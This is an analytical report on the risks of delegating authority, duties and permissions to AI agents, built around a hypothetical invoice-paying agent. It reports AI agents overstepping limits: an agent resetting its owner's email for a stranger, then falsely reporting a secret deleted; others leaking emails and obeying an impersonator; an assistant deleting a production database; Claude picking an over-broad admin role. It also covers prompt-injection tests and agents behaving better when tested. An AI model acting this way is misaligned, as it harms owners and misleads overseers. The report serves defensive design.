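### Permissions that exceed competence

Suppose the firm lets the agent update suppliers' bank details. The agent can easily open a supplier's record and replace the account number, but it can't reliably tell whether a request really comes from the supplier.

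A fraudster posing as a supplier writes to ask the firm to use a new account. The agent updates the record, and over the next month it pays four genuine invoices of £4,000 each into the fraudster's account. The firm loses £16,000 and finds out only when the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. The agent has broken no rule, and each payment was under the limit.

A trial could easily miss this weakness. If all the requests in the trial are genuine, the agent updates every record correctly and appears fully competent. Only a trial with forged requests would show whether the agent has the ability its permission requires.

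Ability can also fall after the firm grants a permission. In another HAVEit case, the car's sensors work less well than usual, for instance because of the surroundings. The machine can no longer handle the highly automated mode, so the car automatically withdraws permission for that mode and leaves the driver with the other two.

The firm could copy this for failures that software can detect. If the database of suppliers' phone numbers is offline, for example, the accounting software could block changes to bank details until it is back. Deception is harder to handle, because an agent that believes a forged email gives no sign that its ability has failed.

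### Authority in an emergency

The rule can support giving authority to a machine rather than a person. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a car may need the authority to act without its driver's consent. In their first case, a distracted driver does nothing when the vehicle in front brakes sharply. The car's computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

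Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it notices the driver's inaction, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning as needed. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the chances of avoiding the accident are:

with a warning: d × n × r

with automatic braking: d × n

Automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, because it doesn't depend on *r*. With invented values of 0.95 for *d*, 0.98 for *n* and 0.7 for *r*, a warning prevents about 65% of the accidents and automatic braking about 93%.

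The computer can also mistake a safe situation for a dangerous one. It does so equally often in both designs, but a false warning is an annoyance, whereas sudden braking on a clear road may cause a rear-end collision. The formulas leave out how common each situation is. Suppose that one in 10,000 moments when the driver isn't braking is dangerous, and that the computer misreads one safe moment in 1,000. It will then brake needlessly about ten times for every time it brakes with good reason. Braking prevents more of the accidents it is meant for than a warning does, but whether the computer should have the authority to brake also depends on its false alarms.

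In a second case, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. The computer could warn the driver, ignore the steering for a moment ("hard protection"), or stiffen the wheel, which the driver can still turn with more force ("soft protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it blocks a safe lane change whenever the computer is wrong.

Inagaki and Sheridan cite driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, in which the computer made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection, even though hard protection prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them doing what they want. They favour designs such as soft protection, which let the human take back authority.

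The main objection is that a human must always have final authority. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Inagaki and Sheridan accept that automatic intervention is not allowed if the human must always be in control. Billings based his approach to aviation automation on the similar premise that people who remain responsible for safety must also keep effective authority.

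Flemisch's rule supports both sides. Responsibility should not exceed authority, so a driver who will be blamed should keep the final say. But authority should not exceed ability either, and for those few seconds the driver lacks that ability. The conflict disappears only if responsibility moves to the machine's makers along with the authority. Inagaki and Sheridan move towards this view when they question whether it is wise to blame someone who had full authority but no time to use it.

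The invoice agent might need emergency authority if it sees a series of unfamiliar transfers leaving the account at 3 a.m. and can't reach anyone. The firm could let it freeze the account. A false alarm might delay the wages, but the finance director could lift the freeze later that morning. Emergency authority to make payments would be much riskier, because the agent would judge whether there was an emergency, and fraudsters have long invented them, for example by threatening to cancel a firm's insurance unless it pays by midnight. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the computer may misread the road, but nobody is trying to deceive it.

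### Ability beyond permission

Flemisch's ordering protects people from blame for things they couldn't control and prevents incompetent actors from being given control. But it allows ability to exceed authority by any amount, so the invoice agent's ability to delete the ledger and to pay far more than £5,000 doesn't break the rule. It also allows permissions to exceed duties, so the agent may have permissions it doesn't need.

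Some ways of complying with the rule make an agent more dangerous. When an agent is permitted to do something it is unable to do, the firm can withdraw the permission or increase the ability, and the rule allows either. Ability includes resources, so if the agent lacks access to one supplier's record, the firm could comply by giving it the administrator's password for the whole accounting system. The agent could then perform its permitted task, but also many forbidden ones.

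With a cooperative machine, this surplus of ability does little harm. In normal driving, the HAVEit car could drive itself in every mode but was only allowed to suggest a change, leaving the choice to the driver. Its spare ability let it take over when the driver couldn't react. The rule suits machines like this, whose designers settle in advance when the machine will intervene. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) defines a cooperative machine as one that is agreeable and complements human needs, in contrast to a competitive or hostile one. Its marks of cooperation include compatible goals and intentions that each side can predict.

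Flemisch's group often compares an automated vehicle to a horse, which is stronger and faster than its rider but usually leaves the rider in charge. A tiger is also stronger and faster than a human, and a rider could give it the same authority. Flemisch and colleagues remark that there are reasons why people don't ride tigers, and that some intelligent systems offer more scope for cooperation than others. The rule of matching authority to ability doesn't distinguish the two animals, because they differ in what they do with the ability that nobody authorised them to use.

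A firm can't reliably sort its agents into cooperative and hostile ones beforehand, because an agent that is cooperative on Monday may read a forged email on Tuesday and start working for a fraudster. Its duties, permissions and abilities haven't changed, so if they satisfied the rule for matching them on Monday, they still do on Tuesday. But the agent no longer respects its £5,000 limit, so the money above that limit is now safe only if the bank refuses the payment.

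## What harm can come from the responsibilities an agent is given?

Duties are only one meaning of "responsibility". In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who lost his ship and many of his passengers. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* lists four senses of the word that Hart used the story to distinguish.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a ship captain's duty to keep his passengers safe. Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome. The captain used this sense when he said that winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship, since storms have no duties. Liability responsibility means having to answer for an outcome, as the courts decided the captain must for the loss. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what the rules require and to act on it.

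Suppose the firm's tax return is late. The invoice agent had the duty to file it, a fault at the tax office may have caused the delay, and the firm is liable for the penalty. Only the duty is part of the agent's autonomy, because the firm can set it in advance and it changes what the agent tries to do. Cause and liability depend on what happens later. Capacity exists in advance, but nobody can assign it, so if it is part of autonomy at all, it belongs under capability.

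An agent can have a duty even if it isn't an appropriate target of blame. A farmer can give a dog the duty of guarding the yard, rely on it, and lose his tools when it sleeps through a burglary, but nobody will think the dog deserves punishment. An agent has a duty once someone assigns it and someone counts on it, but blame requires more. Greenberg explains in *What does it say about me* that Hart thought people are responsible for negligence because they have the mental capacities to do what the law requires. A firm can give a language model a tax return to file without first deciding whether the model has such capacities.

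### When nobody else is doing the task

Harm by omission depends on other people leaving the task to the agent, and the risk tends to grow as they get used to doing so. In the first year after the agent takes over the tax return, the bookkeeper still has the deadline in her calendar and asks in January whether the agent has filed. By the third year, she has deleted the reminder and forgotten how to fill in the form. If she leaves, the firm probably won't look for a replacement who knows how to do it.

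The harm from an omission depends largely on how long it goes unnoticed. If a late return costs £100 a day and the bookkeeper checks the morning after the deadline, the firm loses £100. If nobody checks until the tax office writes 60 days later, it loses £6,000. Omissions are also hard to spot because they leave little evidence. An unfiled return leaves no record, whereas a duplicate payment appears on the bank statement.

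### How much people hand over

People can also remain responsible for checking an agent's work but gradually stop doing it. In early 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 previous sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

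The agent's longest stretches of work without stopping also grew. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only reason users were handing over more. On Anthropic's wider platform, where other companies build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of actions in the most complex tasks.

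Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous action. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

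A later experiment suggests that people asked to approve each of an agent's steps usually fail to reject a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code for coding tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

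Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a deleted file wouldn't matter to them, so they may have been less careful than with their own work. But ordinary users approve 97% of such requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, which suggests that people examine an agent's work when the decision is big enough and they aren't asked every minute.

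A firm that relies on a clerk to approve payments should expect something similar, and perhaps worse. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a clerk may have to call the supplier to learn whether an invoice is genuine.

### Broad duties and the permissions they attract

A duty to "pay each undisputed invoice on its due date" leaves the agent little to decide, but a duty to "keep our costs down" lets it choose the means. The agent might pay suppliers late, dispute valid invoices or cancel the firm's insurance, each of which reduces costs at least for a while.

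Even in a fairly narrow task, an agent has some choice about what to try when the obvious method fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked both actions.

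The second incident also shows how giving an agent a duty can lead people to give it more permissions. If the firm makes the invoice agent responsible for staff expenses, somebody will soon have to give it access to the expenses system. Next it may need access to the shared mailbox, because staff send their receipts there. Each request is reasonable, and refusing it would leave the agent without the permissions it needs to carry out its duty. But nobody has an equally pressing reason to withdraw the access when the duty ends.

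Claude Code's users have widened its permissions in this way by writing rules that let certain commands run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of this is probably due to impatience with approval requests, so the figures show that permissions grow with use, but not how much of the growth comes from new duties.

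### Whom the agent should obey

An agent can be given a clear task without being told who may give it instructions. For example, an agent told only to "look after my email" has no guidance on what to do when a stranger asks for a copy of a message. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied such cases by inviting 20 AI researchers to interact with a group of agents for two weeks and try to break them.

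The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine and an account on the chat service Discord. The agents also used email, and they could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions. People other than their owners could message them, and many of the failures began with those messages.

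One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner, and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she kept pressing, Ash offered to reset its whole email setup, asked her to confirm, and went ahead with the reset. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash had damaged its owner's property for someone it didn't work for, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand.

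A false report from the invoice agent that it has filed the tax return makes harm by omission more likely, because the bookkeeper then has no reason to ask about the return. If the agent said nothing, she might eventually ask.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed its owner's mailbox. It refused to give a stranger the social security number in one of the emails. When he asked for the full emails instead, it sent them, including the number and the owner's bank details. Ash sent the same person a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be in a hurry.

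In another case, Ash had named several researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained, rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded a larger one. Eventually Ash agreed to leave the server and refused to respond to other users, who lost its help over a dispute they had no part in. When the owner told Ash to stay, it complied at once.

Some of the researchers also impersonated an owner. One changed his Discord name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to obey him. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory files and gave him administrative access.

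Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully. Writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions would help on Discord, but the agent would need another way to verify the owner's identity over email or telephone.

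The agents didn't obey everyone. Jarvis refused to alter a bank account number in a stored email, although it shared storage with the mail server and could have made the change. Doug and Mira, two agents with the same model and the same owner, received the same request from a non-owner to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, so knowing an agent's model and owner wasn't enough to predict whether it would comply with an outsider's request.

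These are case studies, and Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how often agents fail. Their participants were looking for failures, and the paper leaves out some of the unsuccessful attempts. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study therefore shows that such failures can happen with real tools and conversations, but not that they are common.

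Newer models may also be harder to redirect. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material that the agent would read. On average, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, and none succeeded with it. But resisting hidden instructions is a different ability from knowing which of three colleagues may tell the invoice agent to delay a payment.

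### Who gets the blame

How carefully a firm defines its agent's duties may depend partly on whether it expects to be blamed when something goes wrong. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how British and American participants assign blame. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI on scales from 0 to 100, including how far each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved. The two were rated separately, so a participant could give both the maximum.

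The second experiment varied the AI's freedom. In one version the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose hacking. In the last version the AI chose both the goal and the method.

| What the AI decided | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
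| The goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The user got much less of the blame after giving a broad instruction than after giving a specific one. If real customers and courts judge the same way, a firm has some incentive to tell its agent to "improve cash flow" without asking how it will do so.

However, the first two versions differ in more than the AI's freedom. The first user ordered a crime and the second made an innocent request, so participants may have been responding to the user's intentions. The last two versions are a better comparison because the user is innocent in both. Between those two, the extra freedom made no significant difference to how much participants thought the AI had caused the losses. This suggests that the user's intentions explain a good part of the result.

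When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose hacking, participants rated the person over 90 for both cause and blame and the AI under 30. They seem to hold people to a stricter standard than software for the same decision.

The description of the system also affected the ratings. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the ratings of the user but barely changed those of the AI. In another experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, this description lowered the user's score for causing the losses from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. These are opinions about one invented crime, and a court might not share them. But they suggest that a firm could look less culpable merely because its supplier describes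 the AI as several parts instead of one.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that an autonomous agent can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Carro and Lagnado describe this "responsibility gap" as the suggestion that people who deploy sufficiently autonomous AI may no longer be held responsible for its actions. The argument is that blaming someone is fair only if they could control or foresee what happened. When the invoice agent finds an unexpected way to cause a loss, the finance director didn't choose or foresee it, and the agent isn't an appropriate target for blame, so there is nobody to blame.

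Ash's email reset shows how hard it can be to assign fault. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the researcher who requested the reset, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open.

One reply is that the firm can assign and record people's duties before anything goes wrong. The finance director can foresee that the agent will some day pay a forged invoice, even if she can't foresee which one. Suppose the firm has made her responsible for reviewing payments every Friday, and she has the time and the records to do it. If she skips the review for two months, she is to blame for skipping it, even if she couldn't have predicted the particular forgery. This fits Hart's account of negligence, because she was capable of doing what her role required.

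The record has to be kept up to date. *Models for responsibility assignment* describes models that show who holds which responsibility in a system, and gives several reasons why those responsibilities may shift. The organisation may restructure, people may leave or have too much to do, and new responsibilities may emerge once the system is in use. If the director moves to another job and nobody takes over her Friday review, the record still names her even though she no longer does it. A record can also be unfair from the start if it names a clerk who could never have checked the payments properly.

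The reply narrows the gap but doesn't fully close it, because everyone may do what the record requires and the agent may still cause a loss that a reasonable review would have missed. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, although the firm may still have to compensate the supplier. For safety, the record is more useful earlier, when it gives somebody a reason to look at the payments on Friday.

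### Duties as part of the program

A firm could also write the agent's duties into the software that runs it. Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, propose making responsibility a programming-language construct, like functions and modules. They divide it into three aspects. The mandate states the intended task in ordinary language. Executable contracts determine which tools the agent may use, who may call on it, which resources it may reach and when it needs a person's approval. Attribution links each proposed action to the agent responsible, along with the decision to allow or refuse the action and the action's effect.

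In their example, written in a language called Touba, an agent called InvoiceDesk coordinates the work and another called InvoiceClerk enters each invoice in a register. The program declares that InvoiceDesk may use InvoiceClerk and that InvoiceClerk accepts calls from InvoiceDesk, and the software allows the handover only if both declarations are present. Only InvoiceClerk may use the tool that writes to the register.

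Lo and colleagues tested these contracts with scripted decisions in place of a live model. When the desk tried to write to the register itself, the software refused and the register stayed empty. The software also refused when a person had approved an action but the tool lacked permission to write. When the clerk, limited to one write, tried a second, the first entry remained and no second entry was made. The tests show that the software can refuse forbidden actions, but not how often a real model would attempt them.

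The larger trial tested seven live models on seven business tasks, including purchasing and invoice reconciliation, with five ways of building the agent, two of which used Touba. Five repetitions of each combination made 1,225 runs, of which 67 failed. In 36 of the failures the agent used up its allowance of operations, and in the other 31 it produced the wrong result.

All 24 failures under Touba were wrong results, and the logs contain no refusals. The agents stayed within their permissions but still failed at their duties. In some purchasing runs, the agent obtained the required approval before placing an order, but the recorded values didn't meet the conditions of the task. Other runs ended before the agent had made a required follow-up entry. Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, completed every task with every method, so the trial can't show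 which method works best for them.

In the terms used here, only the mandate is a responsibility. The executable contracts are enforced permissions, which the software checks before each action. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that a program can check whether an agent has fulfilled its mandate only if somebody supplies explicit criteria for success. For the invoice agent, a separate program could compare the invoices due with the payments on the bank statement each evening and send the bookkeeper a list of any missing payments. This would work for "pay each undisputed invoice on its due date", but nobody could write such a program for "keep our costs down" without first deciding which savings the firm would accept.

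## What harm can come from the actions an agent is permitted?

An agent can cause harm through an action it was allowed to take. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The user had authorised the assistant to make purchases, so in a sense it had permission to buy the ticket. The airline treated the order as the user's own, and the payment went through because the assistant had the means to pay.

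### Permission, power and access

People use "authorisation" to mean permission, institutional power or access, but an agent can have any one of these without the others. Permission means the principal allows an act. Institutional power means the act counts as the principal's own, as when a manager's signature commits a firm to a contract. Access means the act succeeds if the agent attempts it, because the login works and nothing blocks the request.

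Jones and Sergot analysed institutional power in 1996 using the idea that one act can "count as" another within an institution. For example, typing a name into a box counts as signing only if the parties have agreed that it does. Artikis and Sergot argue that designers need to specify permission, obligation and institutional power when agents come from parties with competing interests. Such agents may break the rules by accident or on purpose, so designers can't assume that a forbidden act won't happen.

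| The invoice agent's situation | Permission | Power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director lets it sign a courier contract, but the courier accepts only directors' signatures, on a website the agent can't enter | yes | no | no |
| A stationery supplier treats orders from its email address as binding. The firm has forbidden it to order and closed the mailbox, but hasn't told the supplier | no | yes | no |
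| It can delete a £7,000 invoice from the ledger, which is against the rules and doesn't cancel the debt | no | no | yes |

The finance director can withdraw a permission by email and remove access by cancelling a login, but to withdraw institutional power she has to tell everyone who relies on it. She could easily forget the stationery supplier. If she does, and a colleague reopens the mailbox next year for some other purpose, an order sent from it will still bind the firm.

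Power also affects the size of the harm. If the agent can sign contracts in the firm's name, it can commit the firm to a three-year service at £2,000 a month. That costs £72,000 in total, although each payment is well below the £5,000 limit.

### Instructions and enforcement

Suppose the £5,000 limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's prompt. The model takes it into account when choosing what to do, and will probably keep to it nearly every time. A prompt can also carry guidance that no bank could enforce, such as "query any invoice that looks unusual". But the agent's login would still work for payments above the limit. Shajari accepts that role prompts and instructions can steer an agent's behaviour, but says they don't by themselves create an enforceable boundary.

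Suppose that 2,000 times a year, exceeding the limit would help the agent finish a task, and that it obeys the instruction 99.9% of the time. That leaves two breaches a year, and the instruction doesn't cap their size. A fraudster who searches for wording that produces a breach makes one more likely. If the bank rejects any payment above £5,000 from the agent's login, the limit holds however often the agent tries to exceed it.

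A permission limits harm only if something other than the agent enforces it, as KAoS did with its policies. No such enforcement stopped the Replit assistant that Rabanser and colleagues describe from deleting a production database. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a preprint by an IBM architect, divides the work between separate components. For an invoice, the agent would only propose a payment. A second program would decide whether the rules allow it, and a third would issue a digital token for that exact payment. A gateway in front of the bank would check the token before sending any money.

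Goujon reports no empirical results, but argues that under this design every act that gets through the gateway must carry a verified authorisation. The argument assumes that every route to the bank passes through a correctly working gateway, that nobody has stolen the keys that sign the tokens, and that the payment sent is the one that was checked. If the agent can also log in to the bank's website, it can bypass the gateway. Even when the assumptions hold, the gateway establishes only that a payment is within the rules, so a payment on the forged £4,800 invoice would get a valid token.

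An agent's actions are easier to guard when it sends structured requests to a service than when it operates a website with a mouse and keyboard. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a structured request names the operation and its details, so the service can identify the caller, check the fields and record the request. When the agent uses a mouse and keyboard, the software guarding its actions has to work out what each click will do.

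The other party to a transaction can also enforce limits on an agent. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the airline in their story could have required a human to confirm the purchase. This would help even a user who had set no limits, but the user can't make the airline do it.

### Authority that follows the evidence

A fixed limit can become unsuitable when circumstances change. Shajari's model of continuous authorisation recalculates what an agent may do whenever a relevant change occurs. It distinguishes four things:

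- K_g, technical capability, is everything that agent g can do with its model, tools and credentials.
- R_g, the assigned role, is the job the agent has been given.
- A_{d,u,g}, the authority ceiling, is the most that principal u allows agent g to do in domain d, such as trading or paying invoices.
- A_eff, effective authority, is the part of the ceiling that current evidence and policy justify at time t.

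Leaving out some of the indices, the model says:

A_eff = F(A_{d,u,g}, X_t, E*_t, C_t, P_u)

A_eff ⪯ A_{d,u,g}

X_t is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. E*_t is the evidence that is valid and applies to that state, C_t is the set of claims that evidence supports, and P_u is the policy that sets how much risk to accept. The second line means that effective authority is never more permissive than the ceiling in any respect. K_g and R_g don't appear in the formula because neither skill nor a role confers authority.

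Authority in this model has many dimensions, including which actions the agent may take, on which resources, up to what value, with whose approval and until when. Some changes therefore make authority neither larger nor smaller overall, such as raising the invoice agent's payment limit while ending its payments abroad. The agent may not take any consequential action that the ceiling doesn't mention.

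Suppose the firm set its agent's £5,000 ceiling after a trial with British suppliers, then started buying from overseas. The trial results don't show that the agent can recognise a forged overseas invoice, so the firm's policy might require a clerk to approve every overseas payment. After a successful trial with overseas suppliers, the agent could again make payments of up to £5,000 without approval, but only the finance director could raise the ceiling.

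An approval can also go out of date while an action waits in a queue. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, describes a purchasing agent that keeps using an old approval after the user has reduced its spending limit. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and attaching that number, called an epoch, to every approved action. If a payment leaves the queue under epoch 41 when the current epoch is 42, the gateway rejects it and the agent has to request approval again.

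Shajari tested the model in six scenarios on an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker. No order could exceed $30,000, and in normal market conditions the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a state that the agent's earlier evaluation hadn't covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose simulated orders for a human to approve. It regained its authority to trade live when normal conditions returned.

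A second policy, written for a principal who tolerates more risk, used the same evidence but let the agent trade live up to $5,000. In a control case, changing the colour theme of the program's dashboard did not affect authority. An order approved before a cut in authority never reached the broker.

Shajari set the changes in advance and told the software which changes mattered, so the tests show only that the prototype follows its own rules. In a separate benchmark, recalculating authority took about 3.6 millionths of a second, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Noticing the change is harder, and Shajari acknowledges that the old authority stays in force until the system does so. The evidence may also be misleading, since an agent that can tell a test from real work might behave better in the test.

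### Giving an agent no more than it needs

Under the principle of least privilege, a program or person should have only the access their task requires. This limits the damage from any cause, including causes nobody has thought of.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes what happens when a developer ignores this principle with a language model. It defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output to lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The malfunction may come from an invented fact, a planted instruction or another agent that an attacker has taken over. OWASP traces the vulnerability itself to three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

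The invoice agent could have all three. If the tool it uses to read the ledger can also delete the ledger, the agent has excessive functionality. If the tool has only a read function but connects through the administrator's account, the agent has excessive permissions, because anyone who found a flaw in the tool could use that account to do much more than read the ledger. If the agent can change a supplier's bank details without anyone confirming the change, it has excessive autonomy.

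OWASP's terms don't match the ones used here. Its "permissions" mostly means access, and its "autonomy" means how far an agent acts without someone checking. But the division is useful because each problem has its own remedy. The firm can remove the delete function, give the tool a read-only account, and require a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for phone app developers, similarly recommends few permissions, tools with narrow functions, and human approval for all high-impact operations.

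Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. An administrator can read a program's code to see which files it opens, but can't find this out in advance for an agent that works out its own steps. The firm could give the agent too little access at first and add more as the agent runs into obstacles, but it would have to decide each time whether the task needed the addition.

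The duty also limits how far the firm can cut the agent's permissions, since an agent that pays suppliers needs some way to send money. But the firm can limit when the agent has access. The invoice agent needs the tax office login for only a few days a year, so the firm can switch off its access to that login for the rest of the year.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege doesn't stop someone else from misusing the access an agent needs. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program with valid permissions that acts for someone who lacks them. The fraudster who sends the forged £4,800 invoice can't log in to the firm's bank account, but the agent can, so the fraudster only has to persuade the agent to pay the invoice.

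Shapira and colleagues documented a case in which a researcher asked an agent, Ash, for an email reset. The researcher had no right to change the owner's mailbox, but Ash had access to it, and no access control blocked the reset. Nobody stole a password or broke into the machine.

All three of OWASP's root causes seem to have contributed. Ash could run any command on its machine, those commands could alter the owner's email setup, and Ash didn't need the owner's approval to run them. Before the reset, Ash asked the researcher for confirmation, not the owner. An approval step protects the owner only if the request goes to someone entitled to approve it.

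A check on the agent's identity can't detect a confused deputy, because the request really does come from the agent. The check also has to cover the person behind the request. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent what the finance director earns, and the agent has access to the payroll. The accounting software could allow the agent only what both it and the clerk may do:

allowed = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

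The clerk may not read the payroll, so the request fails even if the agent sees no problem with it.

This doesn't work for invoices, because suppliers have no permissions at the firm, so every invoice would fail. The authority to pay can instead come from the purchase order that somebody at the firm placed, and the invoice can serve only as a claim that the goods have arrived. If the payment software requires a matching order, it won't pay a forged invoice for goods that nobody ordered, however convincing the forgery is. A fraudster who knows about a real order could still get a forged invoice paid.

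Shajari describes CapScope, a system that applies a similar idea more generally. It derives the limits for a whole task from trusted input alone and keeps each agent's permissions outside the text the model reads. It then checks every tool call against the requesting agent's permissions. A planted instruction can still change what the agent tries to do, but it can't add to the agent's permissions.

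### Small actions that add up

A limit on each action does not restrict how many actions the agent may take. Suppose the firm's account holds £400,000 and the agent begins paying forged invoices of £5,000 each, one every ten seconds. It would empty the account in about 13 minutes with 80 payments, each within the limit. A human bookkeeper could make the same mistake, but would probably need days to make that many payments and might become suspicious after the first few.

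The firm can limit the total an agent pays out each day. With a limit of £20,000, an agent that goes wrong early on Saturday can lose at most £60,000 before someone checks on Monday morning. The limit has to leave room for ordinary business, such as the £18,000 of invoices that fall due on a busy Friday.

A rate limit doesn't cap the eventual loss, but it gives people time to react. At one payment every ten minutes, emptying the account takes more than 13 hours. A clerk has a fair chance of noticing before then on a working day, but the limit may not help overnight.

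Irreversible actions need their own rule because noticing them afterwards is of little use. The user in Shavit and colleagues' story noticed the plane ticket too late for a refund. A waiting period makes such an action reversible while it lasts. For example, the firm could hold every payment to a new bank account for a day, which most suppliers would tolerate. Goujon's design goes further and requires every action that software takes by itself to be reversible. A firm could hardly meet that requirement for payments unless the bank and the supplier cooperated.

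An agent can use up computing resources as well as money. Foster lists runaway consumption of resources among the recurring failures of agents now in use. Operating systems have long capped a program's memory or computing time, but Foster notes that these caps aren't tied to the value of the program's goal. An agent might run up £300 in model fees while investigating a £40 discrepancy on an invoice. A budget for each task would prevent this. Zhu and Cai put rate and cost limits in the software around the model, which doesn't rely on the model to track its own usage.

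Limits on totals and rates don't help when the harm comes from combining two different actions. The agent may need access to the payroll to reimburse staff expenses, and access to email to write to suppliers about their invoices. Those permissions also let it email the payroll to a supplier, and a single email is enough to do the damage. The firm could block outgoing mail in any session in which the agent has opened the payroll. It could also split the work between two agents, but this fails if the one that reads the payroll passes the figures to the one that sends email. Shajari leaves combinations across several agents to future work and says that controls on each message between agents don't solve the problem.

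### Passing rights to another agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent uses a second agent to read scanned invoices. The safe rule is that an agent can pass on only rights it already has:

rights passed on ⊆ rights held

Without this rule, an agent could escape any limit by creating a helper with more rights. The invoice agent can't pay £7,000, but if it could create a helper that may pay £50,000, it could make the payment through the helper. A fraudster who deceived the invoice agent could then use the helper's rights too. The invoice agent could also get around its limit by sending a request to an existing treasury agent with a higher limit. If the treasury agent treats any request from another of the company's agents as legitimate, it becomes a confused deputy and makes the payment.

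The helper should usually have fewer permissions than the first agent, because it does only part of the job. The scan reader needs access to the scans but not to the bank. If a forged invoice contains hidden instructions to make a payment, the scan reader can't carry them out. It can still return false information, so the invoice agent should treat its output as data to check against the purchase order.

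Shajari cites a proof by Zhang and Zhang that authority under a fixed ceiling can't amplify itself if every action passes through the checks. Shajari built a prototype but didn't use it to test delegation.

Limits on totals need more care than other rights when an agent passes them to helpers. If the invoice agent copies its £20,000 daily allowance to four helpers, the rule above is satisfied because no helper has a larger allowance than the original agent, but the five agents together can spend £100,000 a day. The firm has to divide the original allowance among them or count all their spending against one shared allowance.

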